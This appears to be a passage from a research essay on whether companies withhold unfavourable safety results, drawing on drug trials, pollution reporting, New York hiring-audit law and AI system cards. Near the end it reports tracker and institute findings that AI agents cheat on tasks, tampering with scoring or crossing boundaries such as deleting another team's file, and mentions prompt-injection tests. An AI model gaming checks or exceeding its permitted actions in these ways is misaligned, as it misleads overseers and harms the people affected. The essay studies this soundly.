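Enforcement has been weak. The FDA can fine those who fail to report results up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*, but Turner and colleagues noted that more than $5 billion in accrued fines had not been collected. In 2026 the FDA found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting rule had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA did not say what period this figure covered. The FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

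FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that companies far too often suppress unfavourable results. That may be true, but the 29.6% figure does not show whether the missing results are unfavourable.

A register for AI would list models and planned safety tests before developers ran the tests. Readers could then tell when a result was missing, which Milgrom's version of the unraveling argument requires. But drug trials are slow and expensive, and the company chooses the main measure in advance, whereas a developer can cheaply run a safety test hundreds of times on successive versions of a model. The register would need a rule about which runs count, or a developer could try a test privately and register it only after seeing that the model would pass.

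These studies of drug trials looked at whether journals exaggerated a drug's benefits, while system cards are largely about harm. Turner and colleagues had previously found that articles about the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely, so the problem is probably not confined to benefits. In their later study, they did not test whether reporting of side effects had improved too.

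### Heavy polluters and outside scrutiny

Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, found that heavy polluters disclosed less selectively than other companies, the opposite of what we would expect if having more to hide made companies more selective. They studied 4,750 publicly traded companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. These details come from a draft of the paper, which they published in 2016 with Zhou as a third author.

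Their measure takes the share of its environmental impacts that a company discloses and subtracts the share of its total environmental damage that those impacts cause. In their example, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and discloses figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the damage, because the company has left out some of the worst. Its score for selective disclosure is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that disclosed mainly its most damaging pollutants would have a negative score.

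Companies that did more damage had lower scores. An increase of one standard deviation in damage went with a fall of about 0.10 in the score, or 0.44 of a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel explain this by arguing that heavy polluters attract activists and journalists, who might catch them giving a misleading picture. In support, they found that the link between damage and fuller disclosure was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in countries with stronger civil liberties. Neither condition had a clear effect on companies in general.

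Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange, which usually imposes stricter reporting rules, also disclosed less selectively. Their average score was −0.106, compared with −0.051 for other companies. Both averages are negative, so both groups tended to disclose a larger share of their damage than of their pollutants.

That may partly reflect how the measure works. In industries such as steel and cement, greenhouse gases cause most of the damage, so a company that reports only those gases still gets a low score. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for each company's main industry, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. A company that discloses nothing scores zero, the same as one that discloses everything. Leaving out the companies that disclosed nothing barely changed their results. But an AI developer that published no system cards would also score zero, so a measure like this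 could be used to judge the contents of the cards but not to detect missing ones.

The result may conflict less with the antidepressant studies than it seems. Marquis and Toffel took their damage figures from Trucost, a research company that estimated them from each company's revenue in different industries and the pollution typical of those industries. The companies ranked as highly damaging were therefore mostly in industries known to be dirty. The negative drug trials, by contrast, contained bad news that outsiders did not yet have. This fits Dye's model, in which a bad reputation alone does not lead companies to hide more.

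Both patterns could occur at the same AI developer. It might publish a long system card for a model widely known to be powerful, because regulators and journalists expect one, and still leave out an unexpected flaw.

Scrutiny should also affect famous developers more than obscure ones, and flagship models more than minor releases. It may work less well for AI than for pollution. Trucost could estimate a company's undisclosed emissions from its revenue and industry, but outsiders have no comparable way to estimate how often an AI model deceives its users if they cannot test it, and they cannot pressure a developer over a model they don't know exists.

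## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission yearly bias audits and publish the results. These audits resemble AI safety reports more closely than drug trials do. Outside auditors test AI systems, and some of them have told researchers about audits that their clients never published.

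### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 applies to tools that help decide whom to hire or promote, for example by sorting CVs or scoring video interviews. It regulates the employer, not the company that made the software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that an employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

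The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a job that attracts 100 men and 100 women. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. A group's impact ratio is its own rate divided by the highest rate of any group:

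Men: 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

Women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78. Under the "four-fifths rule", American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, though this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure. But the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue, so employers with the worst results risk the most by complying.

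Employers also have great freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore disagree about whether the law covers it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. An employer that dislikes its audit results may be able to keep them private legally by giving the tool slightly less weight.

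### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had posted both.

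About 95% of the employers had no visible audit, but the count can't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or seen the results and decided to keep them private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Outsiders can't tell whether a missing document breaks the law because they don't know whether the law required it.

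Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, which is a legitimate way to comply without publishing an audit. Another employer in the study posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was exempt, so a published audit doesn't prove that the employer thought it had to publish one.

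Most of the employers sampled in *Null Compliance* had recently hired Cornell graduates, so they probably offered more professional jobs than the average New York employer.

Null compliance makes it easier to hide a bad result, because an employer that hides a bad audit looks the same as the many employers that never needed one. Buyers in Dye's model likewise can't tell silent sellers apart.

### Audits that clients paid for and did not post

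Removing duplicates from the 18 reports left 13, which contained 386 impact ratios. Nine of those ratios were below 0.8, so 97.7% were at or above it. Wright and colleagues also give a figure of 96%, which does not match. They describe it as a share of reports, but 12 of 13 reports would be 92%, and 17 of 18 would be 94%.

Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were more likely to publish favourable audits. They doubted that almost every tool treated groups so evenly, because auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* had said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers had also said that clients paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results.

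*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report based on the same interviews, also describes clients who received an audit and chose not to publish it. One interviewee who had worked for a maker of hiring tools said that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight" because such a figure was basically grounds for a lawsuit.

This testimony comes from people who handled the unpublished audits, so it is good evidence that some employers withheld results, and the remark about lawsuits suggests why. But the researchers do not report how many audits stayed private or what ratios they contained. Some clients were also waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law, which would be a reason to keep favorable audits private as well as unfavorable ones. Auditors would gain business from stricter enforcement, so they have some interest in describing the problem as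 serious.

One case comes closer to showing that an employer removed an audit because of its poor results. The employer posted the audit and took it down before the students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. Wright and colleagues asked the employer about the removal and got no reply. The employer may have removed the audit because of those ratios, or because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

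Gerchick and colleagues had to drop a different report from their data because it disappeared from a website before they finished checking it. They also found that new audits often replaced old ones at the same web address, so anyone who searches only once will miss such changes.

### A larger collection with many low ratios

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year gathering every audit they could find. They counted the results for each tool and type of job as a separate audit, so one report could contain several. More than half of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

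| | Wright and colleagues | Gerchick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October–November 2023 | July 2023–November 2024 |
| Who posted the audits | Employers | Employers and software vendors |
| Reports | 18, of which 13 distinct | 44, containing 116 audits |
| What they counted | Individual ratios | Audits with at least one low ratio |
| Share below 0.8 | 2.3% (9 of 386) | 53% |

Most of the contradiction disappears once we notice that the two percentages measure different things. A typical audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it among the 53%. A sample audit that Groves reprints has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each ratio independently had the same chance of being low as in the first study, the chance that an audit of this size had at least one low ratio would be:

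1 − (377/386)²³ ≈ 42%

If each ratio had a 3.2% chance of being low instead of 2.3%, 53% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. In practice, low ratios are not independent. A tool that rarely selects Black applicants will probably have low ratios for both Black men and Black women, which concentrates the low ratios in fewer audits. Still, a large share of audits can easily contain a low ratio even when only a small share of all ratios are low. The nine low ratios in the first study could have come from one of its 13 reports or from as many as nine (69%).

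The remaining difference may come from the larger sample, which covers a longer period and includes audits posted by vendors. Its 116 audits reflect fewer than 116 decisions to publish, because an employer that posts a report containing ten audits has made one decision. Some results also appear more than once. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to have posted figures from the same analyses of HireVue's tools.

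The second study weakens the statistical case for selective publication. Wright and colleagues suspected this practice because auditors said that many or most tools violated the four-fifths rule, while almost every published ratio complied with it. But a tool violates the rule if even one group's ratio is too low, so the auditors' estimate should be compared with the share of audits that contain at least one low ratio. That share is 53%, which roughly matches what the auditors described.

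Employers therefore do not publish only clean audits, but they may still publish clean audits more often than others. Suppose employers commissioned 100 audits, of which 80 had a low ratio and 20 were clean. If they published all 20 clean audits and 23 of the others, 53% of the published audits would have a low ratio, even though employers had hidden almost three quarters of the unfavourable ones. The percentage would be the same if they had commissioned only those 43 audits and published them all. Nobody can tell these cases apart without a full count of the audits commissioned.

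Researchers could use audit renewals to test for selective publication without a full count. The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports they had for 2023. If the 12 reports without a 2024 version had worse results in 2023 than the other 13, that would suggest that bad results discourage employers from publishing again, although some employers might have abandoned the tool after a bad audit.

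### How a published audit can look better than the tool

A ratio above 0.8 doesn't always mean the tool treated the group well. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. It also assesses 20 people whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 120, and their ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 were women and all advanced, their rate would be 65 out of 120, which is higher than the men's. The women's ratio would then be 1, and the men's would be 0.92.

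Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation wherever an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

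The choice of comparison group can also hide a low ratio. Under the law, auditors must compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which means that the auditor had used a different comparison group. If a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 42% of a third, the third group's ratio is 0.70 compared with the first group but 0.84 compared with the second. Some audits without a low ratio might therefore have had one under the legal definition.

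Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the first study, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The exemption makes statistical sense because ratios for small groups vary a lot by chance. If a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of advancing and the comparison group advances at exactly 50%, a group of 20 applicants still has about a 13% chance of a ratio below 0.8. Because of this chance variation, a low ratio in 53% of audits does not mean that 53% of the tools discriminate.

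Employers can make an audit less informative by choosing what data goes into it. The rules let them pool their data with that of other employers that use the same tool, so an audit may contain little or nothing about the employer that posts it. When there is too little real data, they may use test data instead. About 16% of the reports did so, and at least one relied on randomly generated applicant scores. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could very easily pick rows of a client's data that give excellent results. Counting missing documents would not reveal any of this, as with the antidepressant trials that journals presented as successes.

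### Weak enforcement

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells such audits.

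The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The check could therefore find flaws in those audits but not employers that had withheld one, so a company that posted a flawed audit was more likely to attract the department's attention than one that posted nothing. The Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter that also covers the hiring law, reported that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

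The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, although the Comptroller believed the law allowed one. Job applicants rarely know that an employer has withheld an audit, so complaints are unlikely to reveal these violations.

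It is unclear whether the city has penalised any employer for withholding an audit since then. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the Comptroller's findings as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study could produce useful evidence, but the law does not require anyone to publish a missing audit.

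### How employers differ from AI developers

Employers have little to gain from publishing a good audit. Applicants rarely find the audits, and few would choose an employer because of its impact ratios. A frontier developer sells its model to customers who may read the system card, so it can benefit from publishing good results. We should expect employers to withhold good results more often than AI developers do, so a low publication rate in New York is weak evidence about how often developers withhold results.

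Outsiders can also notice a missing system card much more easily than a missing bias audit. New York has about 200,000 employers, and nobody knows how many use a tool that the law covers. Frontier developers are far fewer, and they announce their main models publicly. Null compliance is a closer parallel for models that a developer uses only internally, or for tests that it never mentions.

AI developers have more control over the contents of their safety documents than employers have over their bias audits. An employer usually buys its hiring tool, and its auditor may struggle to get data from the vendor, but Local Law 144 specifies which impact ratios the auditor must calculate. A frontier developer has full access to its model and designs many of the tests itself. It can drop a test or change how it scores the answers, whereas an employer covered by the law cannot openly drop an impact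 ratio or change how it is calculated.

The four-fifths rule also gives employers an unusually clear reason to fear publishing an impact ratio below 0.8. Most AI safety results have no familiar legal rule of thumb that would make them look unlawful, so a developer whose model deceives its users in 2% of tests has more room to publish that figure and argue that the risk is acceptable.

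## Counts of which AI models have published safety results

Several groups have counted the AI models that lack published safety results, or graded AI companies on their openness. They found a great deal of safety documentation missing. But none rated each model's risk independently of its documentation, so their figures can't show whether the riskier models are the ones without reports.

### Releases by Chinese companies

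The largest count covers China. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of the models (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1% of the total) had results by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no results for the specific model.

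According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis listed 741 models made for products and 116 research models, then searched their model cards, launch notes and technical reports. It counted only disclosures that gave a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, for example on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements about safe training or testing did not count. DeepSeek, for example, has published a general description of its safety evaluations, but readers can't match it to a result for any particular version.

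SemiAnalysis also did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. That is defensible, since versions can behave differently, but it lowers the percentage. A company that released a flagship and nine smaller versions, and published results only for the flagship, would score 10% under this rule and 100% if researchers treated the family as one model. Even if each of the 31 results covered five releases, only about 18% of the 857 would have results. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name their versions and sizes differently.

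When almost every model lacks published safety results, readers have little reason to think worse of any one model for lacking them. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that companies published results only for the best 3.6% of their models. The published scores would average about 98, and the unpublished ones about 48, barely below the average of 50 for all models.

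Chinese law may partly explain the lack of published results. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They do not require developers to assess a model's risks based on its capabilities, or to publish such an assessment. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies may also have run tests that they kept private.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but the Chinese figure covers releases of every size. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every American release since 2021, including small models and minor updates. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests that covered cyberattacks, biological risks and loss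 of control.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with limited supervision, for example by browsing the web or writing and running code. The AI Agent Index, a project led by the University of Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It covered 45 questions for each agent, with information up to the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the results.

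Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no published data from outside testing. Leon Staufer, who led the study, said that many developers document the underlying language model but disclose little or nothing about the agent they build on it. The agent's tools, memory and planning can create dangers that tests of the model alone would miss. Like SemiAnalysis, the index therefore did not count one system's card as a card for another.

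The researchers also recorded how autonomous each agent was, which gives at least a rough measure of risk. Browser agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy and had the most missing safety information, at 64% of the relevant questions, compared with 43% for chat agents. That difference seems to fit the pattern that critics of AI developers describe, but agents for business tasks were missing almost as much as browser agents, at 63%.

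The counts for individual agents suggest the opposite pattern. The researchers classed 13 of the 30 agents as having "frontier levels" of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of those. Developers had published internal safety results for only five of the 30. If those five include the four highly autonomous agents, then developers had published results for four of the 13 highly autonomous agents (31%), compared with one of the other 17 (6%).

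Differences between companies may explain this. All four agents with system cards came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish more than most companies and also build highly autonomous agents. Comet, a browser agent that the researchers considered one of the riskiest and least transparent, came from Perplexity. Autonomy is also an imperfect measure of risk, because an agent that acts alone may be well protected against attacks. The researchers relied largely on what developers had disclosed, so they may have found it harder to judge the autonomy of agents with little documentation.

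### Grades for whole companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers on 100 indicators of openness since 2023. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and made several stricter, so a company's score could fall even if it published as much as before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) presents the project as a study of how developers' transparency changes over time.

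An index like this can show whether a company is more open about capabilities than about risks. Staufer saw such an imbalance among AI agents and called it a weaker form of "safety washing". But scores for a single model don't show whether a company is more open about some models than others. For example, a company that meets 80% of the indicators on capabilities and 40% of those on risks for its flagship model has been less open about risks, but it may have been more or less open about that model than about its safer ones.

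The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire, which five completed. A panel of seven experts then assigned the grades. Two areas are especially relevant here. "Information sharing" covers a company's openness, and "current harms" covers its models' safety test results, its safeguards and its record of incidents.

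| Company | Information sharing | Current harms | Overall score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B− | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | C− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | C− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D− | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | D− | F | 0.33 |

The more open companies also had better grades for current harms. Converting the letter grades to numbers on the index's scale gives a correlation of about 0.79 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This fits the idea that the public knows least about the companies with the worst safety records.

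This is weaker evidence of selective disclosure than it seems, because none of the ten information-sharing indicators measures what share of a company's models have a safety report. The indicators include whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it answered the institute's questionnaire, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could do well on most of them and still publish nothing about its most troubling model.

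Missing documents can also directly lower a company's safety grade. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment because the reviewers had little or nothing of substance to assess. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice. Using those grades to show that unsafe companies publish less would partly count the same missing documents twice.

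The index also judges risk assessment on each company's current flagship model. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared a single model or model family from each of eight companies, such as GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI. With one model per company, readers cannot tell whether a company treats its riskier models differently from its safer ones.

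### How differences between companies can mislead

Combining counts from different companies can make disclosure look selective when it isn't. Suppose two companies have 20 models each, and neither considers risk when deciding which models to publish cards for. The first has five risky models and publishes cards for 80% of both its risky and its safer models. The second has 15 risky models and publishes cards for 20% of both groups. Together they have published cards for 35% of their risky models and 65% of their safer ones.

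Combining companies can also hide selective disclosure. Now suppose that the open company makes the most capable models, so 15 of its 20 are risky, while only five of the secretive company's are. Both publish cards for their safer models more often:

| | Risky models with a card | Safer models with a card |
|---|---|---|
| *No selection at either company* | | |
| Open company | 4 of 5 (80%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
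| Secretive company | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Combined | 7 of 20 (35%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| *Selection at both companies* | | |
| Open company | 12 of 15 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Secretive company | 1 of 5 (20%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Combined | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

In the second case, each company's publication rate is 20 percentage points lower for its risky models than for its other models, but the combined rate is 10 points higher for risky models. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

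Both cases are plausible for AI. Models prone to misbehave may come more often from companies that publish little, as in the first case. Many of the most capable models come from large developers that publish long cards, as in the second.

### How to test the claim properly

A proper test would start with a list of every model each company released during a set period, including small and cheap ones. SemiAnalysis has shown that researchers can compile such a list for nine companies. Researchers would have to decide in advance whether a new size or a minor update counts as a separate model.

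Someone would then rate each model's risk without looking at its documents, ideally without knowing which models had any. The ratings should be based on observed behaviour and on the same outside tests, run under the same conditions. Asking a model whether it misbehaved doesn't work well. When UK AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat on tests, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

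Ratings suitable for comparing models within a company exist, but testers don't always publish them in a usable form. In July 2025 the Chinese research institute CAICT published risk ratings for 15 models from three companies: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low and nine as medium. SemiAnalysis counted releases from all three companies. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT anonymises most of its safety test results, so outsiders can't match them to the models' documents.

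A different group of researchers would use archived web pages to record what was public on the day of each launch. For each model, they should note whether the card gives a result for the kind of risk they are studying, whether that result is for the version launched, and when it appeared. A simple yes or no would be too crude, because a card can leave out the test on which the model did worst.

Finally, the researchers would compare models from the same company. They could take every pair in which only one model had a card, leave out pairs with equal risk, and count how often the model without a card was riskier. If companies ignore risk when deciding whether to publish a card, this should happen about half the time. In the example without selection, it happens in 24 of 48 pairs, or 50%. In the example with selection, it happens in 39 of 48, or 81%, even though the combined figures showed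 the opposite pattern.

Comparisons between models from the same company can still mislead. A company may spend less on both safety training and documentation for its cheaper models, which would then misbehave more and have fewer cards even if nobody had looked at the test results before deciding what to publish. Practices also change over time, so an old model without a card may differ from a new one with a card in many ways. Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing models of similar price and date, but they would have fewer pairs. Even a clear result would not show why the documents were missing.

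### A small trial with cheating rates

In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, which supplies the kind of independent rating that such a study needs. The tracker includes reports on 78 models and, for 20 of them, a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

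The table shows eight of the 20 models. Some of the rates come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
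| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary enormously between companies, but Google is the only company whose own models differ much from each other. OpenAI's two models differ by three runs in a thousand, Anthropic's are tied, and xAI has only one model. The Future of Life Institute's grades for openness don't consistently match the cheating rates. xAI received a low grade and Grok cheated often, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more often, although Google DeepMind received one of the better grades.

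These rates cover only the risk half of the test, which also requires a record of which models had a card at launch and what each card contained about cheating. A card for an earlier version would not be enough. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often that model misbehaved in simulated coding tasks, but Gray Swan tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer's own figure would also be hard to compare with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definition of cheating would differ.

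Even a complete record of the cards for these eight models could not settle the question. Suppose that one of Google's three models and one of OpenAI's two had no card at launch, and that each was its company's worst cheater. If both companies had chosen at random which model to leave undocumented, this would still happen one time in six (1/3 × 1/2). The other two companies would add no evidence, because Anthropic's models are tied and xAI has only one. So even the most suspicious pattern could easily be a coincidence. A reassuring pattern, in which the undocumented models cheated least, would be equally weak evidence.

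Other measures of cheating agree only roughly with Gray Swan's. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gemini's rate was 75% and Grok's was 78%. Both tests show Claude cheating far less than Gemini or Grok, but they could easily disagree about the smaller differences between one company's models.

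Britain's AI Security Institute measured how often AI models cheated in hacking exercises, including several models from the same developer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The GPT-5.4 rate comes from 475 runs. If the institute ran the other models about as often, chance could produce a gap of about four percentage points between two models equally likely to cheat. The gaps within each company are smaller, so these figures can't establish which of a company's models is the riskiest.

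The choice of risk matters too. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Google had both the model that cheated most and the two that best resisted this attack. Researchers who chose the measure after seeing which models had cards could probably find one that supported the accusation and another that contradicted it.

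A convincing study would need far more models. If companies published no card for 40% of their riskier models and 20% of their safer ones, researchers would need about 160 models, half of them riskier and half safer, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Gray Swan has reports for half that number of models, and its cheating test covers an eighth.

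## Flagship models released with late, partial or missing safety reports

When a prominent model comes out without a safety report, journalists usually ask the company why, and the company often publishes something later. Outsiders can then compare the stated reason with the later report and see whether the company had bad news to hide, which they couldn't learn from counting documents.

### Reports that arrived late

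Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, but said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson said that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn found that Google still had not published a card. They thought the model was almost certainly powerful enough to fall under the White House commitments. Google had also agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, which calls for public reports on the capabilities and limitations of advanced AI systems.

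Nolan and Kahn also asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, but the spokesperson did not answer. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models, and in Seoul it had promised to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

The safety results came out within weeks, which is consistent with Google simply having been in a hurry. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that companies that can't keep such promises are "clearly releasing models too quickly". Even a short delay matters, because reporters compare a model with its rivals mostly at launch. A company that expected a bad reaction to its safety results could soften it by publishing them late, though there is no sign that Google intended this.

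Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", a label that makes it less clear when a safety report is due. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's cards, has no entry for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released that model only as an experimental one. An experimental model can do the same harm as a finished one if the public can use it, so the label doesn't show that a card was unnecessary.

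Researchers measuring such delays can easily get the dates wrong. Google's index lists the Gemini 2.5 Pro card under the date of its latest update, 27 June 2025, which is three months after the model's launch. A card can also gain content after launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 7 August 2025 and added a section on monitoring the model's written reasoning more than eight months later.

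In early 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the agent's system card, according to Nolan and Kahn. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer eventually published, so the case is evidence of delay rather than lasting concealment.

### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In May it included the model in a new web page of safety test results but did not write a card.

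Among the well-known gaps in safety reporting, GPT-4.1's missing system card most clearly contradicts the claim that developers hide their most dangerous models, but only if risk is equated with capability. OpenAI had published cards for the more capable reasoning models it already offered, but not for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's stated reason for the omission also matches the scope of the voluntary commitments.

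Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the dangerous-capability results of the more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any of Google's critical levels, but it includes results for Flash itself on child safety and other harmful content. If a stronger model can't do something dangerous, a weaker one from the same family probably can't either. This justifies skipping some tests but not the model card, because a weaker model may be easier to talk into giving a harmful answer.

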